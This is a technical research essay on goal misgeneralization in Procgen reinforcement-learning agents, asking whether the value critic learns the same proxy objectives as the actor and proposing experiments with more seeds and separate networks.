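| 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.90 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.90 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.90 | 3.80 |

The correct forecast gains nothing from the third key, since two keys are enough for two chests. The critic that counts keys keeps rising, and by the end it forecasts almost four chests in a level that has two. (The correct column is slightly simplified, because spare keys also make the first two easier to find.)

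The level of the estimate is as informative as its rise. If a critic gave every key on the screen the same value, wherever it was, its estimate would not change at the third key either, because picking up a key only moves its picture from the maze to the inventory. But the estimate would be about twice as high as it should be from the start. Detecting this requires converting the critic's scale to points, and one could work out the conversion from training levels where the agent reliably opens a known number of chests.

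A rise in the value estimate at the third key could also be partly correct for this agent. It tends not to open the last chest until it has every key, so each spare key it collects brings it closer to opening that chest. But extra keys in the inventory sometimes distract it, which should lower the estimate.

A cleaner test would compare two images with the same two chests and no keys left in the maze, one with two keys in the inventory and one with four. The correct forecast would be the same for both, or lower for the image with four keys if they distract the agent more. The critic that counts keys would give 1.90 and 3.80. The test should begin with small numbers, because an inventory with more keys than the agent ever held in training would be a new kind of image.

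### The Heist agent that took the blue key first

Keys and Chests is a modified version of Heist, another Procgen game. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks on its way to a gem, which is the only source of reward.

A later study trained a small network on Heist for about 800 million steps and tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each arm held one of the three keys or the gem. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

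The researchers could change this preference by adding the same number to every activation in one convolutional layer. The agent took the green key first in up to 94% of trials with a positive offset, and the red key first in up to 52% with a negative one. They also found that the average activation in one channel of the same layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. A positive offset may therefore work by making the network's activations resemble those from later in the game.

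An activation that rises as the agent completes each stage would help a critic estimate value, because the correct value also rises towards the end of an episode. But the study's published summary includes no value estimates. The study measured the effect of each change to the network by which object the agent then went for.

The cross-shaped maze would be a good place to record the value estimate because keys are useless there, so picking one up should hardly change a correct estimate. If the estimate rose anyway, the critic would be treating the key as progress towards the gem, as it was in training. Recording the estimate while adding the offsets would also show whether the critic uses the same activations as the actor. If a positive offset makes the whole network respond as if the game were nearly finished, it should raise the estimate as well as redirect the agent.

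### The yellow gem and the red line

In the coloured-object maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, 95% confidence interval about 81% to 94%).

The team said this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. The training rewards were consistent with collecting either lines or yellow objects, because the rewarded object was always a yellow line.

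The same problem applies to the critic. Suppose touching either object ends the episode, and the critic's estimate at the start of a test maze is 9 points. If the gem is worth 10 points and the line nothing, the correct forecast is about 8.9, and the critic is almost exactly right. If only the line is rewarded, the correct forecast is at most 1.1, and the critic is about 8 points too high. The network, the image and the estimate are the same in both cases. CoinRun did not have this problem, because the coin remained the rewarded object wherever it was.

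Researchers could still test which feature the critic responds to without judging whether the response is right. They could show it the same maze with only the gem, only the red line, and neither, and compare the three estimates. If its estimate were highest with the gem, the critic would have generalised by colour, as the actor mostly did.

### Which colour the network detects

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this preference on a much larger scale. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes, using a simplified maze of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends. They recorded which object each agent reached first and how long the episodes lasted, but not the critic's value estimates.

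The researchers traced most of the preference to the way images store colour. Because yellow combines red and green, an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the red or green channel alone. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel would respond to a green line anyway, so this apparent preference for shape may reflect colour instead. The explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

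The actor and critic could also rely on different colour channels. If the actor relied mostly on red and the critic mostly on green, a red line might attract the agent without raising the value estimate. Testing the critic with a red line and a green line separately would reveal this.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a problem with the original 89% result. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

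An agent with no preference would therefore still choose the gem more often, because the gem is more often the only visible object. If the agent always goes for a lone visible object and otherwise picks at random, it chooses the gem in 50% + (80% − 50%)/2, or 65%, of mazes. The observed 89% is well above that, so the preference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

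If the shrinking also removed the yellow line from many training images, and the agent usually found the line anyway, a good critic would have learned to predict reward without seeing it. A weak response to the gem or the red line might then mean only that visible objects have little effect on this critic's estimates. The simplified maze avoids the missing objects, but trained agents reach the goal there in about four steps on average, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the correct value is close to 9.96 nearly everywhere. A critic that gave 9.96 for every image would have made almost no error in training.

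### Choosing training levels by regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three of these tests as simple grid worlds. They wanted to know how many separated levels an agent must see in training to learn the intended objective, and whether a program could find those levels. Their baseline was domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture.

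| Environment | Ordinary level | Separated level | Share of separated levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed independently | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

These thresholds depend on details such as how many copies of each object's position the network receives. In Cheese on a Dish, the team gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage it to rely on the dish. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust when separated levels were rare.

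The team's proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

regret = max V(any policy) − V(current policy)

An agent that follows the proxy does well on ordinary levels but badly on levels that separate the proxy from the intended objective, so its regret is high on those levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two, ignoring the intended objective there lowers average return by at most 0.01, a loss that training may never correct. A search for the agent's worst levels would find a much larger loss. A policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is provably also within ε of the best return on any mixture of these levels.

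The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended objective with 1% separated levels. The strongest combination also made altered copies of stored levels and used an exact solver to find the best possible return. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of separated levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

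Neither regret estimate uses the critic. One subtracts the agent's recent average return from the solver's answer. The other subtracts the same average from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. The critic therefore does not directly affect which levels are chosen, and the team did not report the critic's value estimates.

The second estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where the method that altered levels did worse than domain randomization. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the agent usually opens one and has never opened more. The true regret is about 2, but the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, so the level looks solved.

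Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggested that future work could improve the estimates by using a critic's predictions. That could backfire if the critic had learned the proxy. Suppose an agent once found the cheese, worth 1 point, by accident in a level where it was away from the corner, but now always goes to the corner. The estimate based on returns is 1 − 0 = 1, so the program stores the level. If the program used the critic's prediction instead of the recent return, and the critic predicted reward at the corner, the estimate might be 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. An ordinary level that the agent solves would get about the same score, so the program would not favour keeping the level where the cheese is away from the corner.

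The mistake could then sustain itself, because these methods train the network only on stored levels. Unless separated levels enter the store, the critic gets no training on levels where the corner is empty. A few would probably enter anyway, either while the store was filling up or because the critic was less confident about them. Training on those would lower the forecast at the corner, so the mistake might slow learning rather than cause permanent failure.

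Cheese on a Dish would be a particularly good test for this fault in a critic. Touching the dish ends the episode, and only the cheese gives a reward, so when the agent is about to step onto an empty dish, the correct value is almost exactly 0. A critic that had learned to track the dish would give a value near 1.

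## Seeds, shared networks and replication

All published value estimates for levels with a moved object come from CoinRun and from one group of researchers. The table shows how much data each estimate is based on, including the earlier one from ordinary levels.

| Reading | Trained networks | Images or episodes | Measurement | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoinRun, 2020 (*Understanding RL Vision*) | 1, plus 2 for each number of training levels | A few thousand images | Attribution of the value estimate to objects | On moved-coin levels in 2021 |
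| Moved coin, attribution and features, 2021 | 1 | Not given | The same | Partly, with gradient maps in 2022 |
| Moved coin, value trace, 2021 | 1 | 1 episode | Value estimate at each step | Extended in 2022 |
| With and without a visible coin, 2022 | Not given | 950 images | Average value estimate at four stages | None found |
| Gradient maps, 2022 | Not given | Not given | Effect of each pixel on the value estimate | None found |
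| Permeable wall, 2022 | Not given | 1 plotted episode (114 wall passages for the behaviour) | Value estimate at each step | None found |
| Cheese mazes, Keys and Chests, coloured objects | 0 | 0 | No published value estimates | – |

### How many networks are behind the critic results

Koch and colleagues report in the later revision of their preprint that the agents behaved consistently across training seeds. A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. This finding covers where the agents went, not what their critics output. For the critic results, the team gives the number of images and wall passages but not the number of networks.

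The value estimates probably came from a single network. The team refers to "the critic" and labels its training curve as that of "the CoinRun agent". Reward normalization also puts each critic on its own scale, so averaging several would have required a conversion that the team doesn't mention. The code is public, but a script for recording value estimates could run on one saved network or on ten, so it might not show how many the team used. The 2021 value trace could come from a second network, or the team could have used the same one again in 2022.

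A large number of images can't make up for having only one network. Suppose the coin's true effect on the value estimate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of τ, and between images within a run with a standard deviation of σ. With k networks and m images for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(τ²/k + σ²/(km))

If the standard deviation between networks (τ) is 5 percentage points and the standard deviation between images within a network (σ) is 10, testing one network on 950 images gives a standard error of 5.01 points. Using a million images would only reduce it to 5.00, but testing five networks on 190 images each, the same total as before, would reduce it to 2.26. It is also impossible to estimate τ from one network.

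Nobody has measured τ for these critics. The best evidence on how much training runs differ concerns actors. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested them on the same 1,000 levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference, although they navigated the maze just as well. With a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

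These mazes were tiny, and red and green were equally good cues for a yellow line. In CoinRun, the end wall is large and always present at the end of a level, so I expect most critics to learn to use it. I therefore expect the high value at a bare end wall to appear again after retraining, but a small effect of the coin could easily change.

### What a shared trunk can hide

The actor and critic share a trunk, so one output may use a coin signal that the other does not. If the trunk detects coins, it may have learned to do so only through the critic's training, since an actor that runs right hardly needs to detect them on ordinary levels.

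Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that a PPO agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels didn't represent the coin at all. They trained a separate network to decide when this agent should hand control to an expert agent that had trained on moved coins. One version of the network received the raw image, and it handed over control 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's features from the layer before the policy's output, and it handed over control 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges.

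This is suggestive, but the second version may not have used a coin signal because asking near ledges already worked well. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, and the second version did far better than the agent alone. Training a probe to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test. If the features don't encode the coin and the critic uses them too, as it would in many shared designs, the critic can't respond to the coin either.

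In another experiment, the agent asked for help when the actor's action probabilities were unusually uncertain. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. The actor may therefore respond to the missing coin, even though the critic in the 2022 chart gave similar estimates with and without a coin. But an agent can spend hundreds of steps at the wall, so even a modest rate of requests there would produce many of them. The wall also blocks most actions, which makes it harder for the actor to favor one.

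Separate networks would show which features each output learns by itself. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared shared and separate networks across the Procgen games using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With 16 equally likely levels, features that identify the level exactly carry 4 bits of information about it, and features that narrow it down to eight carry 1 bit.

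| Information in the features | Actor, change after separation | Critic, change after separation |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row fits the different tasks of the policy and the critic. Suppose two CoinRun frames look the same, but the coin is 50 steps away in one and 300 in the other. Moving right is correct in both, but the correct values are about 9.5 and 7.4. A critic can give both correct values only by recognising the level.

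The increase in the actor's value information is more surprising, because a separate actor is not trained directly to predict value. Garcin and colleagues found that the agent visited states whose images contained more value information, while the fraction the actor extracted hardly changed. The critic affects which states the agent visits even when the networks share no layers, because it supplies the advantages that train the actor.

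These results make it plausible that an actor and critic would learn different proxies, but the team did not test moved coins. Separate networks might increase the mismatch at the permeable wall or remove it.

### Critics that memorise levels

In 2021, Raileanu and Fergus argued that learning a value function could cause an agent to overfit. They improved performance on new Procgen levels by separating the value and policy networks.

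Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered an explanation based on temporal-difference learning, in which a critic learns partly from its own next forecast. They split the critic's error into patterns across states. In their simplest model, with a table of values instead of a network, each pattern shrinks in proportion to

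exp(−t(1 − γκ))

where t is training time and κ describes how smoothly the pattern changes from one state to the next. For a constant error, κ = 1, so with γ = 0.999 the rate is 0.001. For an error with κ = 0, the rate is 1, a thousand times faster. The critic therefore learns sharp differences between states long before it gets the overall level right. In a neural network, this encourages features that separate neighbouring states, so that training on one state has little effect on the estimates for others.

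In their experiments, networks trained this way generalized less between states than networks trained with policy gradients, the family that includes PPO's actor update. That would fit an actor that keeps moving right almost anywhere and a critic whose estimates change beyond the permeable wall. But the tasks in those experiments had frequent rewards, while CoinRun has one reward at the end. PPO's targets with λ = 0.95 also depend less on the value estimate for the next state than those of the simplest temporal-difference method.

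Overfitting is unlikely to explain the high value at the end wall. A critic that had memorised scenery from training shouldn't systematically give higher estimates at the ends of new levels, because their scenery would be different. If the test levels reused training scenery, it might give a high estimate at the end of a familiar level whether or not the coin was there. Using new levels for the test images would rule out this explanation.

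With 100,000 training levels, memorisation should also matter less. Garcin and colleagues proved that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on the full range of levels is at most

√(2D² × I / N)

where N is the number of training levels, I is the actor's information about which level it is in, and D is twice the largest possible value. For CoinRun, D is 20. Even if the actor's features identified every level perfectly, I would be ln(100,000), or about 11.5, and the gap would be at most 0.3 points out of 10. This bound covers new levels of the same kind, not levels with moved coins, and it limits the loss of return, not the critic's error.

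The critic can also be checked directly. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measures stiffness, the extent to which training on one state pushes the network in the same direction as training on another. It does this for 16,384 states in agents trained on between 1 and 200 levels. In CoinRun, researchers could measure stiffness between an end wall with a coin and one without. High stiffness would mean that every reward at a wall with a coin had also raised the value estimate for a wall without one.

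### The critic when some training coins move

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor failed far less often when 2% of training coins were placed at random. They also trained agents with 3%, 6% and 11%, but did not publish value estimates for any of them, and no other study seems to have measured a critic across the same range.

Placing the coin randomly in even 2% of levels could train the critic on many frames of a bare end wall, because an agent that misses the coin stays at the wall until time runs out. If 20 of 1,000 levels early in training have a randomly placed coin, and a third of those 20 runs reach the wall with 850 steps left, they produce about 5,700 frames of a bare end wall. The final 10 steps of each of the 980 ordinary levels produce 9,800 frames with the coin at the wall. More than a third of the frames in this comparison therefore show a bare wall.

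The critic's estimate at the bare wall would fall gradually. If the critic outputs 10 there, PPO's target is only about 0.2 points lower, much as in the permeable-wall example. But the estimate would halve in about 35 rounds if the network met its target each time, and the training settings give roughly 3,000 rounds. The end of each episode should speed up the decline slightly if the code treats running out of time as the end of all reward.

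The critic could therefore learn that a bare wall is worth little before the actor learns to collect coins. It could also learn this without learning that a coin in the middle of a level is valuable. Saving the network throughout training and recording both responses would show which came first.

### What others have repeated

A brief search found no repeat of the 2022 critic readings, whether with PPO, another algorithm or separate networks. The replications by Shah and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues covered only the agents' behaviour. Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment with 1,000 environment seeds, which vary the levels but not the trained network.

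Some of the missing measurements might not need new training. Trinh and colleagues trained one PPO agent on ordinary levels and another on levels where the coin had been moved. If the saved networks still exist, it would be useful to compare both critics on the same frames, since the second should have learned to assign a low value to an end wall with no coin.

Garcin and colleagues also promised to release their trained networks, including shared and separate versions for Procgen. Running the CoinRun networks on levels where the coin has been moved could give a first comparison of the two designs. One would need to check how many levels the networks were trained on, because a critic that had memorised a small set of levels would be a poor substitute for the critic in the 2022 paper.

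### A stronger experiment

The basic measurement would use four versions of each frame: with a coin and an end wall, with only the coin, with only the wall, and with neither. The character, hazards and background would stay the same. The program should change the level before drawing it, because editing the finished image could leave marks that the network responds to. It should also check that the coin is still visible at 64 by 64 pixels, since shrinking made objects disappear in the coloured-object maze.

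If V(c, w) is the value estimate with the coin present or absent (c = 1 or 0) and the wall present or absent (w = 1 or 0), the interaction is

V(1, 1) − V(1, 0) − V(0, 1) + V(0, 0)

A critic that adds separate amounts for the coin and the wall has an interaction of zero. One that responds only to a coin beside a wall has a large positive interaction. One that responds only to the wall also has an interaction of zero, but its estimate doesn't change when the coin disappears. Repeating the four combinations of coin and wall, each present or absent, at several places in the level would separate the wall's effect from the effect of having passed the last hazards. Adding an unfamiliar but harmless object would show how much the estimate changes when anything new appears.

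Each network should count as one observation, however many frames it processes. The table shows what researchers could establish with different numbers of networks. The last column assumes that the coin's effect varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each network processes enough frames to make image noise negligible.

| Networks tested | If all show a pattern, share of training runs likely to show it (95% confidence) | 95% interval on the average coin effect |
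|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% | Cannot be calculated |
| 5 | At least 55% | ±6.2 points |
| 10 | At least 74% | ±3.6 points |
| 20 | At least 86% | ±2.3 points |

Training ten agents with a shared trunk and ten with separate actor and critic networks would be a reasonable start. At the 30 GPU hours per run that Langosco and colleagues reported, the twenty runs would take about 600 GPU hours, and probably more because the separate networks are larger. A simpler version of CoinRun could greatly reduce the compute needed, since simplifying the coloured-object maze cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes.

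A third group could use the method from *Phasic Policy Gradient*, which trains separate networks but periodically transfers features from the value function into the policy network. If the actor responded to the coin in this group but not in the fully separate one, the transferred features would be a likely cause.

Even when the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic influences the actor through the advantages. One could remove this influence by freezing a trained actor, recording its episodes on ordinary levels, and training several new critics to predict the rewards it collected. If all the new critics gave high estimates at an end wall with no coin, the ordinary levels and the prediction task would be enough to produce the error. If only the original critic did, its training alongside the actor would be the more likely cause.
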